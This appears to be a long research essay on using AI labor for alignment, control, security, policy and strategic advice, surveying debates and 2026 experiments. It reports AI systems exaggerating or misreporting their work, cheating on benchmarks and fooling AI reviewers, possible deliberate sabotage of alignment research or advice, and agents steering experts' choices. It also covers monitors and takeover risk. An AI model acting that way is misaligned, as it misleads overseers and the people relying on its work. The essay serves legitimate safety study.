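An engineer can test an AI system's patch for a power grid's software by repeating the original attack. But if the system advises a chief executive to release a model now, nobody can also try waiting and compare the results. The system might give bad advice deliberately, or because it learned in training to say what people like to hear, and the executive may never find out. This is probably the best reason to doubt the epistemic uses of AI labor, but it also applies to much technical work.

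### Sabotage

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggested that alignment research might be the worst use of AI labor, because people would be asking a system to align itself without knowing whether it was helping or undermining them. He found it much easier to see how AI could help with something like countermeasures against new weapons. Cotra replied that a misaligned system would have reason to spoil any use of AI labor, including biodefence and epistemic work.

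Wiblin replied that how the plan looks depends on how hard people expect alignment to be. Someone who thinks it is extremely hard would assume that any solution an AI proposed was sabotage, so the plan seems to contradict itself. Someone who thinks it is fairly easy expects to have a brilliant AI they can trust, and would naturally use it for everything else. Cotra agreed that everything is easier if nobody has to worry about alignment early on. But the usual plan, as she understands it, is for people who don't yet know whether they can trust their systems. Until they have good reason to trust the results, they must either check everything, which slows the work down, or stop checking and risk giving the AI systems the power to take over.

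Cotra seems right about the motive, but a misaligned system could sabotage some kinds of work more easily than others. If it designed a protective mask that didn't work, testing would probably reveal the fault. It could still hold back a better design, because testing one mask wouldn't show whether a better one was possible. Bad strategic advice and subtly wrong theories of alignment are much harder to detect. So Wiblin's worry about alignment research also applies to strategic advice, but applies less to biodefence.

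### Grades that reward mistakes

An AI system with no hidden goals can still give bad advice if the people who trained it couldn't recognise good advice. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer discusses this "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) and attributes it to John Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they train a system by grading its answers, it may learn to repeat their mistakes in a form they find convincing.

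Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but perhaps only slightly. Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or another researcher, Paul Christiano, was right about how suddenly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and an AI system might also make reasonable points without anyone being able to tell whether it was correct. Clymer adds that this could be a problem whenever people want advice that doesn't already match their opinions.

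Yudkowsky gave an example about strategy in the discussion under Clymer's earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy wants to train an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's belief in "AGI in 2050" comes from social conformity. The foundation can train the AI only on material the foundation has produced. Whenever it runs an essay contest to find its own mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who says the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those judges' decisions would presumably learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky said his own institute would have the same problem, because training tends to exploit the flaws in whatever the judges use to tell good answers from bad.

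### Clymer's panel of advisers

Clymer proposes grading a system on how it forms its beliefs more than on whether the grader agrees with them. Graders would check whether it revises its beliefs sensibly given new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. Developers would reduce bias further by training several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. A developer could ask the parliament whether to deploy a model, and it would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before giving one combined answer.

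The developer would first test the panel on questions with known answers. For example, it could train the agents only on data from before 2021, then see whether they forecast later events better than people did and how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 they could rediscover. Clymer's standard for trusting the panel is that it reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would.

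These tests would provide a lot of evidence about a system's skill at forecasting and discovery, but the developer would still have to assume that the skill carried over to decisions about deployment. Clymer accepts that it might not. For example, a system could learn a lot about the minimum wage and then tell politicians whatever suited their ideology, because training had rewarded it for reasoning that seemed sensible to people. He thinks honest reporting will carry over to harder questions if the agents are not badly misaligned at the start and can keep one another aligned, but developers would need further research to establish that.

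One reader raised a different objection to the tests, that an AI might be able to tell original research from work people already knew how to evaluate. Hiding the difference could mean withholding so much knowledge from the AI that it would be useless for many kinds of research.

A panel also helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose it has nine members who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they all learned the same errors from the same graders, the vote will be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

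### Overselling without a plan

Some current systems already show a mild form of this problem. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reports that AI systems often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. He was mostly using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and saw this mainly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check. He doesn't think the systems were deliberately sabotaging anything. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. He guesses that training rewarded work that looked good.

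Having a second AI review the work helped somewhat. Some write-ups still convinced the reviewer that the first system had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Work that involved cheating could also get better reviews than honest work because it looked better, even though it achieved less. This is a problem for Clymer's hope that agents will notice when other agents start to go wrong.

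Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the behavior he saw will be much less of a problem within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But he thinks something like it will very likely persist where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. He expects this to hurt safety work more than capabilities research, especially if safety work includes big-picture strategy. His evidence comes mainly from his own use of AI on tasks he says are unusually hard, so most users probably see less of this behavior.

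### Hidden errors in a safety assessment

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research has the same weakness. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, this assessment could look compelling and still be badly wrong.

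Researchers can't safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from it about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

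People make mistakes on such tasks too, but mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may have to hurry because there is so much work to read. If AI systems later both design the measures of alignment and try to improve a model's scores on them, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

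An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper reports a result that would be twice as likely if it weren't. If the papers are independent, they reduce the company's estimate to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system would produce the same ten results as easily as an honest one. The estimate then falls only to about 9%, and ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

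In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes, because a company that trusts an overconfident assessment could deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

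Bowkis and colleagues consider two main remedies:

- Developers could train AI on related tasks that people can check. A system that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, this training may teach the wrong thing, and nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the new tests.
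- Developers could use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, a person might need to judge only the one point on which the argument depends. Some of these smaller questions will still be hard, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

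The assessment could instead rest on a few important papers, which would make the connections between them easier to see. But if an AI chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

The argument is more a forecast than a description of research today. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand current models' behavior by reviewing it directly, though they may want AI help with long transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to make most of the important judgments in the early stages of automation. They support their case with reasoning and examples, and leave most of the experiments that would show how serious the problem is to future work.

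### Is full automation a contradiction?

If people can't follow the research, they might be tempted to leave all of it to AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the system that will do the research is itself alignment work. It would also be the last alignment work people did. Once they had started the system and stopped taking part, it would either be aligned with humanity or not. Conitzer doubts that people can do this work well when they have no clear idea what might happen afterwards.

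Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the automated researchers could simulate human beings faithfully, the process would in a sense still be getting human input. Clymer had described a similar idea in his reply to Yudkowsky. A simulation of Yudkowsky that could work for three months would create one that could work for six, which would create one that could work for twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small enough for the earlier simulation to judge the next. Critics answered that many short pieces of work don't necessarily add up to one long one, and that the first simulation might already be scheming. Clymer said he had described the method mainly to show where people disagreed, and didn't expect it to be efficient. Conitzer considers faithful simulation infeasible today. An imperfect simulation would depend on what an AI had learned about people, so using one would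 again mean relying on the AI's alignment.

Conitzer's argument applies just as well to strategic advice. If a leader always followed an AI adviser, choosing that adviser would be their last strategic decision. Keeping a person formally in charge might not change much. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a program that labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will probably find it much harder to disagree with a superhuman AI.

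The objection is much weaker against partial automation, and Conitzer himself thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea. Even with full automation, the last human contribution wouldn't have to be perfect if the AI systems could find and correct their own flaws, as Greenblatt hopes in his account of deference. But people would need good evidence of that ability before handing over the work, because afterwards they might not be able to tell whether the flaws were shrinking.

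### Drift and misplaced trust

Forethought worries about similar failures in tools for finding out what is true. One of its two main concerns is "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool leads people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if the tool isn't seeking power, because its developers may lack ground truth and improve it against a flawed substitute, such as whether users find its answers helpful. Forethought's extreme example is people giving the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that deserve moral concern.

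The other concern is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrives early could become very hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Somebody with a political agenda could also build a tool that only appears neutral. Lock-in is an extra problem for collective epistemics. Engineers who find a better security monitor, by contrast, can replace the old one without persuading millions of people to change their habits.

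Forethought compares three kinds of tool and worries least about forecasting, because developers can check forecasts against what happens, and a good record is a sound reason to trust the forecaster. Developers could test forecasting even better with models trained only on information from before a certain date, by asking about later events whose outcomes weren't in the training data. But forecasts about the distant future are hard to check in time, and a forecaster that everyone trusted might change the events it predicted.

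The main danger with misinformation tracking is trust lock-in. Building good tools currently takes expertise and editorial judgment, and Forethought thinks responsible developers tend to have more of both. If AI does most of the development, compute will matter more, and irresponsible developers can buy compute too. Forethought wants systems that outsiders can audit, so people can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. It also wants responsible developers to start early, since some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway. Audits could expose a tool that applied its rules unfairly, but people might still disagree about which claims are misleading. Starting early could backfire if a well-meant tool turned out to be mediocre and people kept using it.

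Conceptual research is the hardest case. People are bad at distinguishing ideas that clarify something from ideas that merely feel satisfying, so a system trained on their approval may learn to persuade them. One proposed remedy is self-play, in which AI systems improve by working with or against copies of themselves. This would help only if there were good reason to think that more self-play led towards the truth, and Forethought doesn't claim to have a method that meets this condition. If AI systems judge the ideas, the judges need checking too, and someone has to ensure that their errors shrink as they help train later judges.

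Forethought also suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which might cost less than building their own. This would probably work well for forecasting, but in conceptual research the evaluators would have as much trouble as the developers telling whether an answer was right.

### What people can check

Forecasting and conceptual research are both epistemic, but they are at opposite ends of Forethought's comparison. Technical work varies just as much. For example, Anthropic has had AI agents look for ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception, and it can score the results on safety benchmarks. It is much harder to tell whether a good score means the model will be honest in an unfamiliar and dangerous situation. Each of the six uses includes some work that people can check fairly easily and some that they can't.

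| Use | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Whether a method improves a model's score on an honesty test | Whether the test says much about a more capable model |
| Control | Whether a monitor catches attacks that testers have planted | Whether it would catch an attack nobody has thought of |
| Cybersecurity | Whether a patch stops a known attack | Whether any serious flaws remain |
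| Governance support | Whether an inspection method detects a staged violation | Whether a treaty will survive a change of government |
| Strategic advice | Whether a rival releases a model by a given date | Whether waiting was the right decision |
| Collective epistemics | Whether a cited source contains a claim | Whether a new way of framing a moral question is an improvement |

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research told him to drop his division of research into three kinds and instead ask how easy the work is to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this was what ultimately mattered, but thought people still needed to know what makes some work easier to verify. He considers experiments and formal proofs among the most important factors.

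Even experimental work can depend on judgments that no experiment prompts anyone to make. Another reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, roughly one millisecond and roughly ten. Both measurements could be repeatable, but the reader thought one relied on a false assumption about what it was measuring, which a researcher who only repeated the experiments might never notice. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could plausibly test it.

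But the same reader pointed out that nobody can confirm an AI's verdict that a paper isn't missing any key idea, just as nobody can confirm a report that a company's controls have no flaws left. Carlsmith thinks that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, this problem is much like getting good suggestions from AI in other fields. His broader plan is to use automated empirical research to test and improve ways of evaluating harder work. Starting with empirical research seems sensible, but a method that works on questions with known answers could still fail on the questions for which people need it most.

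The timing of an answer also matters, as does the harm a mistake would do. A forecast for 2060 will eventually turn out right or wrong, but too late to help anyone train a forecaster now. A company might find out soon after deployment that a new model is misaligned, but only because the model has caused a disaster. The company can survive many wrong forecasts of its rivals' release dates and learn from each of them. It would therefore have better grounds for trusting an AI's short-term forecasts than the AI's assessment of whether a new model is safe, though the first is an epistemic use and the second is part of technical research.

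Redwood Research suggests that people could defer to AI on some tasks while still checking its work on others. For a single decision, a chief executive might rely on an AI adviser for short-term forecasts and ask it for evidence on everything else, without letting it make the final recommendation. The executive's staff could check each piece of evidence and still be misled, because the adviser could give twenty accurate reasons to resume a training run and leave out the one good reason to wait. A second system instructed to argue for waiting might supply that reason, unless its training had left it with the same blind spot.

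## What experiments show about AI performance in each use

Experiments cover the six uses unevenly because work that is hard to check is also hard to test. The most informative are in alignment research, where researchers have tried the same model on problems with a score to improve and on problems without one. Tests of AI advice mostly measure whether people follow it and provide little evidence about whether they should follow it.

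### Alignment failures with a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. These include deception, hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. The study came partly from Anthropic, which makes the model tested, Claude Opus 4.8.

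For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents posted their results on a shared leaderboard and could build on each other's code, but they were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

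The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If the untrained model scored *b*, the trained model scored *s* and a perfect score was 1, the share was

(s − b) / (1 − b).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) of this share over three to five benchmarks. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gives a geometric mean of zero, although the ordinary average is 53%, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part of a fault. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

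Scores improved for all ten faults, and for each fault the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behavior in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it in conversation. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

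Chen and colleagues compared the agents with humans on seven of the ten faults. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's general abilities.

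The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as even. The researchers submitted a plan and never saw how it did, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and got a score for each. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. For example, if all the methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the top score would be about eight points too high. The benchmark that the agents never saw guards against this, so the evidence that the methods work is stronger than the evidence that they beat what good researchers could produce with the same number of attempts.

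An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, a large enough difference to matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This could mean that the agents no longer need such guidance, at least on this kind of problem, or that tuning known methods helps more on this problem than having new ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals were to train the model on its own improved answers, building on a published approach. When Chen and colleagues required more novelty in two extra runs, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking and worse in the one for sycophancy.

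In a smaller test that is closer to what AI companies hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the same ten faults, so the test doesn't show that 60 hours of AI labor can replace the rest of the process.

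A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from any of the 39 attempts. They point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

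*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar loop for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In each round, attack programs find prompts that work on the current model. An automated search then looks for a way to train the model against them, and the safest version that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests goes on to the next round. The improvement extended to X-Teaming, an attack method the researchers kept out of the training. Its average success rate against four models fell from 86% to 31%, which is still a serious problem but lower than the 57% for the best of the leading commercial and open models they tested.

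### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked a Claude Opus 4.8 agent to answer each one well enough for a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differs from the data it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the results.

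The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. But the agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

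The agents' judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned them after experiments too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, which didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although neither judged its paper good enough.

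Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all much alike. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

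Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first set of tools caused them. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

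The two studies used the same model, but their strikingly different results are hard to compare directly because the tasks differed in more than feedback. Chen's agents could fail 149 times and still report a success, while Kirgis's had to produce one good paper. The standards also differed, since beating an untested idea is probably easier than satisfying an expert reviewer at a top conference.

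*rTaste* (2026) tests a smaller part of research judgment, choosing which experiments to run. An agent reads a recent paper and proposes five cheap experiments, and the researchers compare its expectations with each outcome. The agents were weak at judging their own proposals. A simulated team of researchers did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. If this holds more widely, running more copies of a model will increase the amount of labor more than it improves judgment.

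### Control and cybersecurity

In AI control, testers can plant sabotage and count how often a monitor catches it, which gives clear results for the kinds of sabotage they think to plant.

Attack tests in cybersecurity give equally clear feedback, because an agent either gets into the target or doesn't. They are good evidence that a system could do harm, and some evidence that it could help defenders find the same weaknesses first. OpenAI's agents did this before the company resumed training in October.

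An attack test doesn't measure how well an AI system can defend a network. Defence requires more than finding flaws, and the attacker has the easier job. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws and an AI system finds each one with a probability of 90%. An attacker who needs only one flaw is almost certain to succeed. A defender with the same system will miss about ten flaws, and if the chances are independent, the probability of finding all 100 is less than one in 30,000. The defender must also write patches that don't break anything and install them on every machine, ideally before an attack.

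In a better test of defence, AI would protect a system and other people would then attack it with methods the AI hadn't seen. Zheng and colleagues did this for jailbreaks by withholding the X-Teaming attack from the defender. The same design could work for a hospital network or a power grid, as long as the testers attacked only a copy.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has the clearest scores of the epistemic uses. Alur and colleagues reported that their forecasting system matched expert human forecasters on one public benchmark. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. A forecaster can therefore be worth consulting even when a better one is available, if it adds information the others missed.

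An AI system has also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people enter too. This is impressive, though luck has some influence on who wins any single tournament. The tournament also tests forecasting on questions that someone else has already made precise. A head of government who wants to know whether a rival can be trusted doesn't start with a precise question, and finding one may be most of the work.

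### Policy analysis

Governance support covers such varied work that performance on one part is weak evidence of performance on the others. Researchers can fairly easily test how well AI estimates the effect a policy has had. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and economists did the same causal analyses. Their median estimates were generally similar, and the economists produced more of the extreme ones.

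Grundl also had AI models rank the submissions. Every model put two versions of OpenAI's Codex in the top two places, Claude Code third and the human researchers last. This is weaker evidence than the estimates, because AI reviewers may prefer the way AI systems write. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers could be fooled by work that looked better than it was, and the agreement between Grundl's reviewers doesn't rule that out.

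Similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individual runs. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents' answers varied considerably because they chose different methods, such as different ways to measure the quality of a market. Human researchers vary in this way too, but a regulator can afford to run 150 agents and look at the spread, and would hardly ever commission 150 human teams. A regulator who runs only one agent can't tell from its answer how much the result depended on that agent's choices.

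*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a more worrying kind of instability. When Claude Code was told to present the evidence as supporting a claim, its written conclusions changed dramatically while its numerical estimates stayed essentially the same. A reader would have needed both to see that the instruction had changed the interpretation but not the estimates. The pattern did not hold for every agent, so each one needs its own test. A sensible precaution for a minister is to get the estimates first and ask a second person or system to interpret them without seeing the first interpretation.

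### Advice and influence

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic tested how much an AI agent influences experts who are supposed to decide for themselves. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*, 50 professional analysts had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for its members. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

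The researchers had secretly told each analyst's agent to favour one of the two options, picked at random. The agent had to argue for it without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence supported the other option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. The result would be the same if the analysts followed the agent on 72% of the choices and ignored it on the rest.

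Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain at least one choice, but only 15% openly said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

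The agents had less influence on that recommendation. When the agent's position favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the effect on the overall recommendation fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. By that stage, the analysts had calculated a result and could compare it with the cooperative's target. This may have protected them somewhat, although the agent had already influenced the choices behind the result.

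The experiment covered one task, and the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong, so ordinary use may have a weaker effect. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The analysts who used an agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 who had chosen to work without one. Three of the 50 who used an agent made serious errors in method, compared with six of the 11. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the researchers warned, according to Mediafax, that AI may not explain the difference.

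The experiment clearly shows that persuasiveness is not evidence of good advice. The agents were assigned their recommendations at random and still convinced most analysts. An agent that had carefully worked out the better option might have convinced just as many, so a client couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by how convincing they were. A developer who trained an adviser to maximise the share of clients who accept its recommendations could easily mistake persuasiveness for good advice.

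People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that the radiologists performed no better on average. They gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own judgments as independent, which can make someone much too confident when both are based on the same evidence.

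For example, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan, and a shadow on the scan triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. A radiologist who sees the shadow, hears that the AI has also found something, and counts this as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would put the chance at 50%. If the AI was responding to the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should have stayed at 25%. A chief executive could make the same mistake by treating an AI adviser's warning as confirmation of a staff report that the adviser had read.

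Agarwal and colleagues measured whether people performed better with AI help, which the Anthropic experiment did not. A test of strategic advice needs to measure this too, but doing so is much harder for decisions such as whether to deploy a model or negotiate with a rival, because there are few comparable cases and no scan to re-examine. Researchers could start with smaller, frequent decisions whose results are known, but they would then have to show that good advice on those decisions predicts good advice on large ones.

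### Public reasoning

Ratings of AI-written Community Notes on X are better feedback than one side's approval, but a note that people on both sides like can still be wrong. The ratings also don't show whether access to AI makes a group reason better. TecnoAndroid reports that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Participants were much less willing to admit ignorance when they saw an AI suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

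Since all the suggestions were wrong, the experiments don't show whether a normal AI system, which is often right, would make people better or worse informed overall. They do suggest that an epistemic tool should sometimes decline to answer. Many people's most accurate answer is that they don't know, and a tool that always offers something plausible could stop them from giving it.

Shared tools could also make a society's opinions less independent. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* describes this risk in its account of the Anthropic experiment. If many research teams use models with the same preferences, their conclusions may seem to confirm one another even though they come partly from the same source. A government that consulted five think tanks might then get fewer than five independent opinions, even if the think tanks had never spoken to each other.

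### Evidence by use

The table gives the best evidence discussed here for each use, including results from earlier sections where they are the most relevant.

| Use | Best evidence | Type of feedback | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Agents reduced ten known faults, but authors rejected their answers to two open research questions | Benchmark scores in the first case, written reviews in the second | Faults that nobody has a benchmark for |
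| Control | A monitor caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 | Review of flagged attempts | Systems that try hard to avoid detection |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the environments that confined them | Whether an attack works | Complete defence against unfamiliar attacks |
| Governance support | AI systems and economists reached similar median estimates of cause and effect | Comparison with people, without a known right answer | Negotiation, verification and regulators' daily work |
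| Strategic advice | AI forecasters compete with skilled people; analysts usually followed an agent's preference | Later events for forecasts; acceptance for advice | Whether advice leads to better large decisions |
| Collective epistemics | People with opposing views rate some AI notes as helpful | Ratings by readers | Whether a society becomes better informed |

These results give some support to the prediction that AI is weaker where feedback is loose. Agents did best when a program scored every attempt, and worst when they had to decide for themselves whether a research direction was still worth pursuing. AI also does well at forecasting, which has clear scores even though it is far from machine learning.

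The economics results fit this pattern less well. Nobody knew the true effects that Grundl's systems were estimating, yet the systems' estimates were much like the economists'. One explanation is that the methods are standard and the work is largely programming, so the systems could use skills they had learned from tasks with better feedback. If that is right, the feedback available during a task matters less than whether the task resembles something developers have already trained AI to do. Some policy analysis might then improve before negotiation does.

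The experiments barely test the prediction for strategic advice. They show that agents can change experts' minds, but don't measure how good the agents' recommendations are. Developers also get feedback on persuasion much faster than on strategy, since they can see at once whether a client agrees with an AI adviser.

A direct test would vary only the feedback. Chen and colleagues came fairly close when they stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results. The share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In another comparison, removing the survey of published research lowered this share more, from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the agents still saw their own scores. Researchers could go further by giving two groups of agents the same open question and number of attempts, showing scores to only one group, and having experts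 grade both groups' work blind.

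## How companies and funders divide AI labor in practice

Experiments can't show how much AI labor anyone puts into each use. The main records are figures AI companies have published about themselves. These cover how much work AI systems do and how independently they do it, but include little about what the work is for.

### What the companies count

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, including Hobbhahn, brings together many of these figures. Three of the figures come up often in discussions of AI labor.

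Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "AI leads" is the second-highest of six levels on the company's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, agents do most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct them and approve the result. At the level below, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close direction and people put the pieces together. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels and none was fully autonomous, so close direction was still much more common than delegation. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model that overrates AI work would inflate the share.

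Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, a figure that does not measure their output. It has separately written that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 included waiting agents at that rate, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment.

The third figure comes from OpenAI, whose research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November 2026. Agents therefore accounted for 85% of the workdays, though an agent's workday may achieve much more or much less than a person's. One project can also shift the ratio a lot. For example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If they all ran throughout, they worked 110,000 eight-hour days, about as many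 as 1,000 people work in five months.

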